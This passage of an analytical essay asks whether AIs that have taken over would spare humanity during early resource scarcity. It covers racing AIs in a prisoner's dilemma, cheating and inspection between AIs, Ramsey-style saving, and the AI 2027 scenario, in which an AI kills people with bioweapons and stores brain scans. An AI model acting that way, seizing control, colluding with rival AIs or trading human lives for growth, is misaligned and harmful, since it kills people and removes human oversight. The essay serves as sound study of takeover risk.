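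The table shows what an AI gets in each case, on a scale where half of everything is worth 1. The weight the AI puts on people's survival is w, and D is what it loses by falling behind. People survive only if both AIs hold back, as with waste heat. The table omits the loss from waiting together because it is so small.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| AI holds back | 1 + w | 1 − D |
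| AI races | 1 + D | 1 |

With yearly doubling, a month's delay and a proportional split, D is 2.9%. If w is larger than that, the AI prefers to hold back as long as it trusts its rival to do the same. If w is smaller, it does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Two such AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both race and get 1 each when they could have had 1 + w each by holding back.

An agreement that neither side could break would be worth making at any w above 15 parts per trillion. So if the AIs' concern for people is between 15 parts per trillion and about 3%, people's lives depend on whether the AIs can make and keep such an agreement. This range includes most levels of concern that people usually call slight.

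The AIs wouldn't all have to care about people. Suppose only one of ten equal AIs does. It could compensate the other nine for waiting a month with it. Each AI loses 15 parts per trillion of its share by waiting, so the caring AI would lose about 150 parts per trillion in total after covering the others' losses. If it gave human needs a weight of one billionth, that would be more than enough to make the deal worthwhile. The others might demand much more than their actual losses, since they would know how much it wanted the deal. They might even threaten people to get compensation for stopping.

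The AIs would also have to check that everyone was keeping to the agreement, and inspectors would have to catch cheaters sooner if growth were faster. A cheater that escapes notice for a month becomes 6% larger than it should be if industry doubles every year, and twice as large as it should be if industry doubles every month.

Some violations would be easy to see, such as a continent covered in solar panels or the heat from thousands of terawatts of industry. A small factory inside an asteroid would be much harder to find, and nobody could call back a probe once it had left. Sandberg warns that the ability to enforce coordination disappears over large distances, so bad ground rules, or none, could lead to enormous waste. Enforcement is easier during the expansion phase, which favours people, because most of the competitors' industry is still in the solar system and light can cross the distances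 between them in hours.

When a small lead is decisive, a cheater could become too strong to punish before the others could react, even if they caught it. Two AIs might avoid this by jointly building a new AI that both had inspected, and handing their industry over to it. If one of them put a weight of w on people and the other put none, a successor that averaged their goals would still put a weight of w/2 on people. It's unclear whether either AI could trust the result enough to give up its independence.

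Equal treatment is also harder to arrange than the table suggests. A limit on industry on Earth would hardly affect an AI with most of its factories on the Moon, but could ruin one without them. The second AI would want compensation, and the two might argue about it for longer than people could wait. An AI that expected to lose the race anyway might decide to risk cheating.

Even a stable agreement between AIs might not include people. Competitors negotiate with those who can harm them or offer them something, and by then people may be able to do neither. Two AIs that cared nothing for people could peacefully divide the Earth's farmland between them. They might also limit waste heat to protect their own machines, but the level they chose might still be deadly for humans. Sparing people requires less sacrifice when AIs are at peace, but at least one party to the agreement must still want to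 spare them.

### Would an early winner end the race?

Soares replied to Christiano that he doesn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspects the two disagree about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If one AI wins quickly, it no longer risks falling behind, and the loss from waiting drops back to a few parts per trillion.

One AI could win before land and heat became serious problems. Suppose an AI starts with a quarter of the world's output and doubles every year while nobody else grows. It has half of the total after 19 months and 90% in less than five years. Solar panels would need 43% of the land once the whole world's energy use had doubled seven times, and the AI's own use would have to double about nine times to reach that level. Electricity and anything else the AI needed for fighting would be scarce much earlier, though.

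This result depends mostly on the assumption that nobody else grows. If the rest of the world automates two years later and then grows just as fast, the leader's share reaches 57% and stays there. Two equal AIs that start two months apart end up with 53% and 47%. The gap is wider if both grow faster, but a lead never becomes a monopoly while their growth rates are equal. To gain a monopoly, the leader needs a war or a technology that the others can't match.

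Competition would also favor AIs that set aside less for people. With m = 10, an AI that sets aside a fifth of its capacity for people loses about nine times out of ten to an otherwise equal rival that sets aside nothing. The winner could then spare everyone with a tiny share of its resources, but it is more likely to be an AI that wasn't sparing anyone during the race. An AI that does care about people might foresee this and do less for them now, reasoning that they would fare even worse under its rival.

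A short race could also do a lot of damage. Christiano expects that relatively weak AIs may kill many people during a takeover, for example by threatening humans to make them back down and then carrying out the threats. An early winner would shorten the period in which sparing people puts an AI at a disadvantage against its rivals, but people would still have to survive that period.

### The proposals to slow down in 2026

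AI companies already face a milder version of this problem. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow development of the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The company warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight.

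On 28 July, employees of several leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted ways to coordinate later and didn't call for a slowdown now. Willison (2026) describes their concern as intense competitive pressure combined with faster progress through automation.

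The signatories want conditional restraint. They want it to be possible for all the companies to slow down together, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma. A September appeal published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asks the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that they negotiate jointly and that third parties can verify. Rival AIs would need something close to this in order to spare the Earth.

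OpenAI unilaterally paused its model training for a while. Its head, Sam Altman, told interviewers that a security breach had forced the pause, according to Axios. The breach hit Hugging Face, another AI company, while an AI was trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A competitor can evidently pause when the alternative looks bad enough, at least if it can lose some time without losing its lead.

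The comparison fails because people at AI companies would be among those hurt. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, included himself when he said that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down." For people who think like him, the weight they put on human survival, w, covers their own lives and is probably larger than D, so they mainly need to know that the other companies will slow down too. AIs competing after a takeover could do without farmland and a mild climate. Any weight they put on human survival would have to come from concern for others, and it could easily be below 3%.

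The companies can also ask governments to enforce an agreement, as the July statement begins to do. AIs that had already taken over would have no government above them, so they would have to enforce any agreement themselves, though they might be better than today's companies at inspecting one another.

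## Which human concerns can wait, and which cannot?

An AI that neglects people during a race might still intend to be generous once it has won. Later abundance can make up for the earlier neglect of some human concerns, such as comfort, wealth and a large future population. People who spend 15 years in cramped housing and then each receive a fortune may well feel that they came out ahead. Someone who wants trillions of happy people to exist loses almost nothing if the first trillion arrive 15 years late.

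Survival can't wait. Extra food next year won't save a person who gets none this year. If solar panels cover a species' habitat and its last members die, moving the panels into space later won't bring the species back. An old city or a coastline built over with factories can't be recovered either. The AI could build a replica later, but that would help only if people didn't care about having the original.

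Some concerns can wait for the young but not for the old. About 60 million people die each year, so more than 800 million would die of ordinary causes during a 14-year expansion. If the AI put off comfort and medicine until the expansion ended, those people would die before receiving either.

### Ramsey's saving problem

A classic problem in economics suggests that a patient AI may treat the present badly, even though it has no need to hurry. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save if it values enjoyment equally whenever it comes. He called valuing later enjoyment less "ethically indefensible."

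Ramsey assumed that there is a highest rate of enjoyment that wealth can bring, which he called Bliss, or B. If a nation spends x in a year and gets enjoyment U(x) from it, then, leaving aside the effort of working, it should save until

saving × U′(x) = B − U(x),

where U′(x) is the enjoyment from spending one more pound. John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey a simple way to see why. Suppose the nation has been saving z pounds a year, and this year it saves one pound less. It then reaches every later stage 1/z of a year late, so it spends that much less time at Bliss and that much more at its present level. At the best rate of saving, this loss exactly equals the enjoyment from the extra pound. An AI's loss from delay works the same way, since whatever it spends now makes it arrive later.

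Ramsey illustrated the rule with a family that has £500 a year. He put Bliss at 8 units of enjoyment and spending £200 a year at 3. At that level, an extra pound of spending adds about a sixtieth of a unit. The family should therefore spend £200 and save £300, because 300 × 1/60 = 5 = 8 − 3. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

Many economists have objected that such a rule asks too much of early generations. Partha Dasgupta works through the problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), using a simple economy with a constant return on investment. The best share of output to save is

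s = (μ − δ)/(σμ).

Here μ is the yearly return, δ is the rate at which the planner discounts future well-being, and σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Dasgupta sets the return at 5% and takes δ and σ from three well-known studies of climate change. The planner should then save 40%, 67% or 98% of output, depending on the study. He calls the last figure "outlandish," especially because it applies however poor the society is at the start. He agrees with the economist Tjalling Koopmans that it is foolish to set δ at or near zero without first checking how that would affect different generations.

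The 40% figure comes from a planner with δ = 3% and σ = 1. In an economy that doubles every year, μ is about 69%, and the same planner would save 96%. High returns make a moderately impatient planner save almost as much as a perfectly patient one. To save only 40%, the planner would have to discount the future at about 42% a year, and an AI that impatient would be dangerous for other reasons.

A higher σ leaves more output for the present. With σ = 3 and no discounting, the planner saves only a third of output, regardless of the return. But σ is high only if additional resources quickly become less valuable as the total grows. For an AI that wants as many happy minds as possible, a thousand times the resources are worth about a thousand times as much, so σ is close to zero. The formula then gives a savings rate above 100%, which in practice means the AI should reinvest everything until growth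 slows.

### A small example

Suppose an automated economy produces 100 units this year, and feeding and housing everyone takes 20 of them. If the AI reinvests those 20 instead and they double every year, it has 20,480 units after ten years, enough to feed and house 1,024 times as many people for a year. An AI that maximizes total years of good life, no matter whose they are, would let everyone starve now because it would lose 8 billion of those years and gain more than 8 trillion later.

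The doubling has to stop eventually, but that doesn't save the people alive today. Suppose the AI will end up supporting 8 trillion people around the Sun, a thousand times today's population, until the Sun burns out. Setting aside a fifth of its early capacity for people now alive delays this by about four months, as before, which loses 2.6 trillion years of life. If everyone now alive would otherwise live another 40 years, letting them die loses only 320 billion years. Starving them is the better choice for this AI whenever the final population is more than about 125 times today's.

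This AI is perfectly patient, but its patience doesn't protect people once robots do all the work, because the AI no longer lives on what people produce. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a vast difference in strength aren't enough to guarantee a catastrophe. The paper considers progressively weaker positions for humanity, and its bleakest case is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future. An AI that lived on human output would have such a stake, much as a farmer has one in a dairy herd, and the more patient it was, the better it would look after people.

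### These people, or people in general?

Ramsey's arithmetic relies on his stated assumption that enjoyments at different times are independent, so the planner can add them up. For a particular person they aren't independent, because she can enjoy next year only if she eats this year. Ramsey partly allows for this by limiting saving, in one of his diagrams, to the most that is "compatible with continued existence," and by keeping the size of his community constant. His planner can therefore make people poor for a long time, but can't let them die and replace them later.

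An AI has that limit only if its objective contains it. Suppose the objective includes the survival of one particular person over T years. It can represent this as a product,

S = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T,

where each s is 1 if she gets what she needs to stay alive that year and 0 if she doesn't. A single zero makes the whole product zero, and nothing the AI provides later can raise it again. An objective that values people in general is a sum over years instead, so a large number later can outweigh a zero now. Both AIs could truthfully say that they care about human life. Only the first would pay for it during the years when it is most expensive.

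Readers of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research argued about which kind of concern an AI might have. Greenblatt accepted that an AI that cares purely about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't spare humans just because they were using the matter first. But he pointed out that people often don't think this way, and suggested that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That is close to the real tradeoff, since by Ord's figures an AI that sets aside a fifth of its starting capacity for people loses about one galaxy.

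One commenter replied that human respect for existing beings has limits. The commenter imagined a planet of conscious creatures whose conventional morality requires them to build a superintelligence that will turn them all, including their children, into paperclips. The creatures would strongly object to any interference, but the commenter expected many humans to demand it anyway. Another commenter thought that humans might upload an alien species against its will if the benefits were large enough. These examples are consistent with people valuing those who already exist, but they suggest that an AI could learn this concern from people and still override it when enough was at stake.

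### What would each form of survival cost?

An AI that values the people now alive could preserve them in several ways. By Greenblatt's rough estimates for Redwood Research, keeping Earth habitable would take the most resources, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI will eventually own. Keeping people in shelters would take less, and uploading them perhaps a trillionth. During early scarcity, a different option could require the fewest resources.

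Shelters, for example, have to produce food without sunlight. Eight billion people eat about 0.9 terawatts' worth of food. If indoor crops turn 2% of the electricity for their lamps into food, the farms need about 45 terawatts, more than twice what humanity uses for everything today. An AI at the start of its expansion couldn't spare that much power. After six doublings, 45 terawatts would be less than 4% of the AI's power, and moving food production indoors would free today's farms and pastures for solar panels that supply about 2,000 terawatts. An AI that wanted people alive but didn't care about the landscape would probably leave the farms alone for the first few years, then move everyone indoors once it had no desert left for panels.

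Uploads may also need a lot of energy at first. In his estimate of lost lives, Bostrom assumed that simulating a brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. On a computer that performs 3 trillion operations per joule, roughly in the range of recent AI chips, that would require 33 kilowatts per person, or about 270 terawatts for everyone. Living bodies in shelters would need only a sixth as much. If 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough, the total for uploads falls below 3 terawatts, less than the shelters would need. Nobody knows which figure is closer. An AI that was short of energy could avoid depending on either figure by scanning people and not running the scans.

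A comfortable life might take a hundred times a person's own weight in matter, or about 8 tonnes. For 8 billion people, that is only about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass. A commenter on the notes thought matter was too valuable for people to have bodies at all. At the physical limits of computing, 8 tonnes could do in one second what all of today's computers would need 3 billion years to do, but an AI in its expansion phase is nowhere near those limits.

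### Scan everyone now, restore them later

Human survival appears able to wait if people can be stored as scans. In the discussion under his post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov suggests that an AI might give up the least to preserve humanity by digitising everyone, then running them as uploads or rebuilding their bodies when it is more convenient. The AI could then start its industrial expansion on Earth at once, without losing galaxies to the delay of working around people.

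An AI that set aside fewer resources for humans could skip the scans. Nesov imagines one that keeps human genetic data and internet archives, then restarts humanity later with a society of AIs that pretend to be human and raise the first generation. He writes that this "kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity." He uses "the future of humanity" to mean all the minds and developments that descend from our civilisation, which needn't include anyone alive today. This outcome could fully satisfy an objective that values people in general.

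Turchin (2018), in *Digital Immortality*, describes a case between the concerns that can wait and those that cannot. He suggests that a future superintelligence could rebuild a model of someone's personality from the records and other traces they left behind. He says this could count as a form of immortality if a copy of a person can be that person.

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, contains the best-known example of scanning. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which has no rival. By early 2030, robots and factories fill large parts of the ocean and the special economic zones that governments have set aside for them, leaving only the areas where people live. Consensus-1 expands around people for about three months, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and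 solar panels. It then decides that people are too much of an impediment and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival."

A footnote adds, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." The story gives this idea little weight. It ends without reviving anyone, and AI 2027 describes the genomes and brain scans as the only surviving artifacts of an earlier era. Consensus-1 has engineered human-like creatures, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves, that sit in something like offices and approve of everything it does. Some of the AI's drives evidently concern people, but these creatures satisfy them better than humans did.

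The ending of AI 2027 is fiction, so it can't show how likely any of this is. It closely fits the early-scarcity objection, because people die when the land runs out, a few years before the AI has much industry in space. AI 2027 also mentions that an AI that considered the Earth special could preserve it and take raw material from Mercury and the asteroids. That would avoid dismantling the planet, but in the story factories cover much of its surface before large-scale mining in space begins, so an AI that cared about the Earth as a place would have to hold back years earlier.

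Scanning has to happen early too. Nesov notes that the AI must form the intention to preserve humanity while there is still something to preserve. The technology must also be ready before the land runs out. If one machine could scan one brain a day, scanning 8 billion people within a year would take about 22 million machines. In the scenario, factories are already making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, so this wouldn't be impossible, but it would be a large project for an AI trying to save resources.

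Then the AI has to restore people. While its economy is still growing, it gains by waiting another year, for the same reasons that led Ramsey's planner to save so much. Once growth slows, people's needs are a negligible share of its resources, so even slight concern for them should be enough for the AI to bring them back. But Ramsey also assumed that the community's motives would never change, so that no later generation would selfishly spend the savings, and that no disaster would destroy them. People in storage would depend on both assumptions. If each year brought a 0.1% chance that the archive would be lost or the AI would lose interest in it, the total risk would be about 4% over 40 years and 63% over a thousand years.

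### Would the restored people be survivors?

Cold Takes' *Imagining yourself as a digital person* argues that people would survive being uploaded. In an imagined conversation, an uploaded woman called Alice agrees that her old body is dead but doesn't think she is. As she sees it, she was put to sleep for a procedure and woke up later, as she had before, and now she lives somewhere new and no longer has back pain. If Alice is right, it shouldn't matter much to her whether she slept for an hour or a century.

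Nesov takes a similar view of cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of restoring them later. He says a frozen brain can't literally come back to life, but a superintelligence might work out the person's mind from the positions of the molecules. Even the smallest structures that matter, such as synapses, contain many atoms, so it would take a lot of damage to erase every trace of these structures.

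A commenter who disagreed with him about what would come back cared about keeping a first-person point of view, and very little about whether someone similar existed in future. To this commenter, a restored copy would be more like a twin who had split off unusually late in life. The objection is hard to dismiss. If a machine could scan Alice without harming her, there would be two people with her memories, and the first Alice would presumably not agree to die because the second was doing well. If the scan killed her, there would be no original to compare with the copy, but it's hard to see how her death would make the copy any more her. One could reply that both are continuations of the Alice who walked in, and that we formed our ordinary idea of a person without having to consider such cases.

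In Greenblatt's notes, an upload doesn't count as a death if the person consented or would be fine with it on reflection. It does count if they wouldn't be, even if they object only because of what happens to them afterwards. The same scan could therefore count as death for the commenter but not for Alice. The mass scanning in AI 2027 would count as death for many of the victims, since nobody asks them or wakes them up.

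People's safety, though, depends less on which theory of identity is true than on which one the AI's objective contains. An AI could know that most people regard a scan without consent as killing and still have an objective that a scan satisfies. Its objective might require even less than a scan. One reader of Greenblatt's notes expected that an AI with some leftover concern for humans would most likely simulate crude versions of them that constantly praised its work.

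Suppose that a stored scan satisfies a fraction q of the AI's concern for a person, and that a living body satisfies all of it. If the AI puts a weight of w on people's survival, it keeps them in their bodies only if

w × (1 − q) > extra cost of bodies.

A patient AI without rivals gives up at most about a billionth more of what it could achieve if it keeps the Earth habitable than if it scans everyone. If scans satisfy half of its concern for people, it leaves them alone as long as that concern has a weight above two billionths, relative to everything else it could achieve. If scans satisfy 99% of its concern, the weight has to be above a ten-millionth. In a race where sparing people loses an AI 2.9% of what it would otherwise win, an AI half satisfied by scans needs a weight of nearly 6% to spare them. An AI 99% satisfied by scans would have to value people's survival at almost three times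 everything else it could achieve, so it would scan them.

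## How much would an AI have to care about people to spare them?

Suppose only keeping people alive would satisfy an AI's concern for them, and scans or replicas would not. The AI then spares them if the weight it puts on their survival is larger than the share of all achievable value it would have to give up for them to survive the expansion.

The table gives the required weight when sparing people delays the AI by a month. The last column shows the same share of $170 billion, the fortune of the billionaire in Yudkowsky's essay about sunlight.

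| The AI's situation | Required weight | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, no rivals | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | $2.50 |
| Discounts at 0.0012% a year, no rivals | 10⁻⁶ | $170,000 |
| Discounts at 1% a year, no rivals | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | $140 million |
| Equal rival, industry doubles every year | 3% | $5 billion |
| Equal rival, industry doubles every month | 33% | $57 billion |
| Equal rival, the leader takes everything | 100% | $170 billion |

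If keeping the Earth habitable delays its expansion by two and a half years instead of a month, a patient AI without rivals still loses less than a billionth of what it would otherwise get, or about $77 on the billionaire's scale. If it has an equal rival that doubles every year and doesn't wait, it loses 70% from the same delay.

The AI may also have to decide before it knows which row applies. Another country might have hidden an AI, or people might still build one. If a patient AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of an equal rival, its expected loss from a month's delay is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or 2,000 times the figure in the top row. The top row applies only to an AI that puts this chance well below one in 2 billion. Almost any real AI would therefore probably have to care about people more than the 10⁻¹¹ level, though a few parts in 100 million is still very little.

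### Do people care this much about anything minor?

Christiano thinks many AIs would meet a threshold this low. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he works out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He argues that human societies would pay far more than that for many minor goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

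A 2024 post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice?*, collects Christiano's longer exchanges with Soares and others. In it, he uses "kindness" narrowly to mean concern for what existing weak creatures themselves want. People kill cows for some gain, but he doesn't think they would do it for an arbitrarily small one. He estimates that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of weak creatures, which is more than a million times a trillionth. Humans are the only example so far of minds this intelligent, so he finds it strange to be 90% sure that AIs will spend less than a trillionth, the view he attributes to Soares and Yudkowsky.

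In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky argues that human kindness came from a long list of historical accidents that an AI wouldn't share. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours and weren't clever enough to keep exact track of debts and kinship. Christiano replies that a long list makes kindness less surprising. If ten separate causes each made humans a bit kinder, other minds probably have ten causes of their own, and a total with many independent parts varies less than any one part. He adds that developers train AIs to imitate humans and reward them for seeming kind.

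That reply is a good answer to the claim that kindness is a fluke. But it assumes that training an AI is about as likely to produce such influences as evolution was, and we can't tell from one example whether that is true.

Christiano concedes that developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, whereas evolution mostly shaped people before they were very clever. He agrees that an AI will eventually stop being kind if its training includes enough cases where kindness is a serious liability. A race for resources during early scarcity supplies such cases. If the competitors keep building successors and keep the ones that win, this selection may remove whatever kindness they started with.

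Christiano's evidence also covers only part of the table. A weight of a millionth is more than enough for a patient AI without rivals, but about 800 times too small for one that discounts the future at 1% a year. For people to survive a race between the AI and an equal rival, the AI would have to give up 3% for them. Rich countries give only roughly 0.3% of their national income in foreign aid, even though the recipients are fellow humans. Christiano doesn't claim otherwise, and he puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at about 50%, mostly because of conflict.

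### The billionaire and the sunlight

Yudkowsky wrote his essay for MIRI against people who want to speed up AI development and who argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compares a superintelligence to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. That is about the same fraction of Arnault's wealth as the Earth's share of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky writes that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but the purchase would then depend almost entirely on his wanting the cookie. Even if Arnault spent $77 each on random goals until he ran out of money, he would fund fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more possible goals than that.

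Perhaps people could buy the sunlight by working for the AI. Economists have long known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country takes six hours to make ten hot dogs and four hours to make fifteen buns, while the other takes ten hours for either batch. If each country specialises, the first saves one hour of work in 26 and the second saves five in 50.

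But this result assumes that the workers continue to exist. It doesn't imply that people can make more from $77 worth of sunlight than a superintelligence could. After cars arrived, it wasn't always profitable for owners to keep feeding their horses. Scarce land makes this worse, because the cropland that feeds one person could, by the earlier estimate, earn about $7,000 a year under solar panels. Trade alone therefore saves only those people whose work is worth more than that to the AI.

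In the comments on the MIRI essay, one reader objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, and another put the total at about $100 million, or around 0.1% of his wealth. So it would have been right to guess that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate. A third reader said that an earlier version of the essay used Bill Gates instead and addressed this objection on the grounds that Gates gives away a great deal, but for purposes he has chosen, and still won't send the money to you.

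Others thought the comparison was unfair because people are asking to keep something they already have, which most people find easier to grant than a gift. One commenter suggested that the right question is whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to hear about it. He wouldn't, but the comparison only works if the AI feels something for people or has somebody to impress.

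Yudkowsky says his analogy is narrow. It concerns a goal that the rich party has no interest in, and it correctly shows that wealth alone doesn't protect anybody in that case. It is much less informative about an AI with a slight interest in people, because the amount of resources needed to spare them would matter a lot to that AI.

In the comment most relevant to early scarcity, an AI is willing to pay $1 for your survival. In an economy that is rapidly taking the Earth apart, somebody has to manufacture your air and food and build you a habitat. That costs more than $1, so you die even though the AI cares about you. On the table's scale, everything Arnault has given to charity would pay for a month's delay if he were patient and unopposed. It wouldn't quite pay for a month if he discounted the future at 1% a year, and he would need about fifty times as much in a race with an equal rival.

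### How hard is it to instil slight care?

Soares doubts that an AI would care about people even enough to spare them. He writes that making an AI care about people a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reconsiders its values, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals.

His main reason is that there are many ways to care about people, and few of them turn out well. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that grants any wish within a small budget, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. Another AI holds people to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. A third counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms, because they are the most numerous. *Niceness is unnatural* similarly argues that human niceness has many details, which a very different mind would fill in differently.

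A small concern for people may also lose out to a similar concern that the AI prefers to act on. Soares says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish in a way that better suited his other values, such as by leading them to learn the meaning of friendship. An AI might likewise prefer to spend its resources on some improved version of humanity rather than on the people who exist.

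Christiano answers that avoiding murder doesn't require such precision. If people try to help some creatures and the creatures hate the plan, people normally try something else. He thinks only an unusual kind of utilitarian would press on with help that its recipients consider as bad as death.

The answer depends largely on whether success means survival or a wonderful future. In most of the bad outcomes that Soares and Yudkowsky describe, people are alive but have foolish wishes granted or have to live by outdated customs. These people have survived the expansion, and the early-scarcity objection is only about survival. The exceptions are outcomes in which the AI replaces or heavily edits people. So the argument that good care is a narrow target is much stronger against the hope of a wonderful future than against the hope of bare survival. During the exchange, Soares moved slightly towards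 thinking that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them.

Oliver Habryka expects an AI that is slightly kind to people to lose that kindness if it thinks hard about it. The AI might decide that living people deserve no more consideration than all the people who could exist instead. Or it might prefer some idealised human, which for a language model could mean a mind well suited to producing internet text. Habryka thinks he might stop favouring existing beings himself if he reflected for long enough. Christiano doesn't believe that humanity as a whole would lose 99% of its kindness by reflecting.

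If Habryka is right, it matters when the AI does its thinking. Scarcity comes early, when the AI may still have roughly the attitudes that training gave it. This is only modestly reassuring, because a superintelligence could do a great deal of philosophy before its industry had doubled once.

An AI that is still deciding how much to care about people has a better reason to spare them, because it can't undo an extinction. Suppose it sees a 1% chance that it will end up putting a weight of one millionth on the people now alive, and otherwise expects to put none. The expected weight is 10⁻⁸, more than 600 times what a patient AI without rivals would need to spare them. It could spare people now and settle the question later. If the AI is racing rivals, though, a weight of 10⁻⁸ is far too small for it to spare them.

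### A slight preference or a slight share?

A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research called it a fallacy to assume, as much of this debate does, that an AI that cares slightly about people will give up a slight share of its resources for them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, unless they want variety or get tired of peaches. They don't fill 1% of their pantry with apples. In the same way, preserving the Earth might take only a billionth of all the galaxies, but an AI that wants one extra galaxy more than it wants the Earth would still choose the galaxy.

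The answer depends on whether an AI values humanity at a fixed amount or as a share of what it has. An AI that delays its expansion by a month loses about 0.3 galaxies, or some 30 billion stars. If it values humanity as highly as one star, it would need to care 30 billion times more to accept that delay. But if it would give up a billionth of whatever it has to spare people, it values humanity at about 20 galaxies, which is more than it loses by waiting, so people are safe if the AI is patient and has no rivals.

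Greenblatt replied that he means the second kind of care, with which an AI would still give people a billionth of its resources after learning how enormous the universe is. He calls the other kind a slight preference. He also thinks the second kind is natural, and people do often give in proportion to their means, as with a tithe.

Training could hardly distinguish an AI that values human survival as a share of the reachable universe from one that values it as a share of what the Earth has to offer, because both would behave identically while the Earth was the largest thing they had to decide about. Suppose an AI learns from decisions about earthly matters that keeping everyone alive is worth 1% of everything at stake. It might carry this over as 1% of the reachable universe, which would be enough in every row of the table without a rival. Or it might carry it over as 1% of what the Earth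 has to offer. Measured in sunlight, that is about 10⁻³³ of the total, far too little for even the most patient AI to spare people.

Greenblatt mentions that an AI might also fail to act on a tiny concern because it never gets around to it. People and organisations are very bad at acting on extremely small priorities, since each one takes some effort to remember and arrange. This is less of a worry for an AI with a weight of a billionth. That concern would be worth 20 galaxies to the AI, and the thinking needed to act on it is trivial by comparison.

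Wavering is a bigger danger, because the AI has to decide again whether to spare people each time its growing industry has a new use for the land they live on. Suppose it reconsiders every month for 14 years, with a 99% chance each time of sticking to its choice. The chance that people are still there at the end is 0.99¹⁶⁸, or about 18%. An AI that barely prefers to spare people, and acts with some randomness, could eventually displace them even though it would choose correctly on most occasions.

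### What if the AI shares human concerns but weighs them differently?

An AI that is indifferent to people puts no weight on them, so it falls short in every row of the table. An AI with a reweighted objective still puts some weight on people, so whether they survive depends on how small that weight has become and how much the AI would have to give up to spare them while resources are scarce.

An AI that undervalues human survival might still spare everyone, depending on its patience, its rivals and how fast industry grows. Suppose human values give the survival of everyone alive the same weight as everything else the AI could achieve, but the AI divides that weight by some factor. A patient AI without rivals could divide it by more than 60 billion and still spare everyone. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the limit is about 1,200. Against an equal rival, it is 35 if industry doubles every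 year and 3 if it doubles every month.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to the premise. They write that partly loading humanlike values into an AI is different from loading all of them with a low weighting that "eventually comes to the fore once other values are saturated." In their example, an AI has every human value except the desire for novelty, and it makes people repeat the same best day forever. An AI may also have drives that only resemble ours, such as an odd form of curiosity or a wish to preserve an edited version of humanity.

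This is a fair objection to treating a reweighted objective as the likely result of today's training. But a reweighted objective is a best case among flawed goals, and people could die even under it, so it is a good test of the early-scarcity objection. The word "eventually" is a problem because the same weight on people could be too small for the first few years and far more than enough later.

### Would a firm rule work better than a weight?

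An AI might spare people without weighing their survival against anything. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks messy AIs with a background in human culture are likely to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would leave humans alone because they were already there, and it would do the same for a civilisation of octopuses. It wouldn't care about humans in particular or create any if there were none.

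In the earlier formula, w·S + V, the weighted AI trades people's survival, S, against everything else, V. It gives people up if sparing them would reduce V by more than w, and early scarcity can make the loss that large. The AI with a rule considers only plans that keep S at 1 and picks the one with the largest V. It would spare people whether doing so meant losing a few parts in a trillion or, in a fast race, a third of everything.

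As long as an AI gives up little by sparing people, nobody could tell from its behaviour how much it cares about them. An AI that gives people's welfare a weight of 0.1% and an AI with an unbreakable rule to spare people would both leave farmland alone in peacetime. They would behave differently only when a serious rival appeared, and by then people might no longer be able to do anything about it.

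The content of the rule matters as much as its firmness. A rule against killing doesn't forbid buying up farmland until nobody can afford bread. In the scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, most people starve that way after robots outbid them. Another participant in the wider debate argues similarly that an AI required to act nicely, but with no ultimately nice goals, would find a way to reach a world without humans while never doing anything mean. To protect people during the expansion, a rule would have to cover side effects such as heat and hunger.

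But a rule that covers side effects can't be absolute. Every large factory has some chance of killing somebody, so an AI that accepted no risk could never build one. It has to tolerate some level of risk, and choosing that level means deciding how many lives a given amount of growth is worth. The firm rule then starts to look like a weight on human lives again, though probably a large one. A rule about territory would avoid some of this. An AI can check whether it is following a rule like "Keep industry off the land where people live, and keep the climate as it is", and such a rule leaves fewer decisions to reopen each month.

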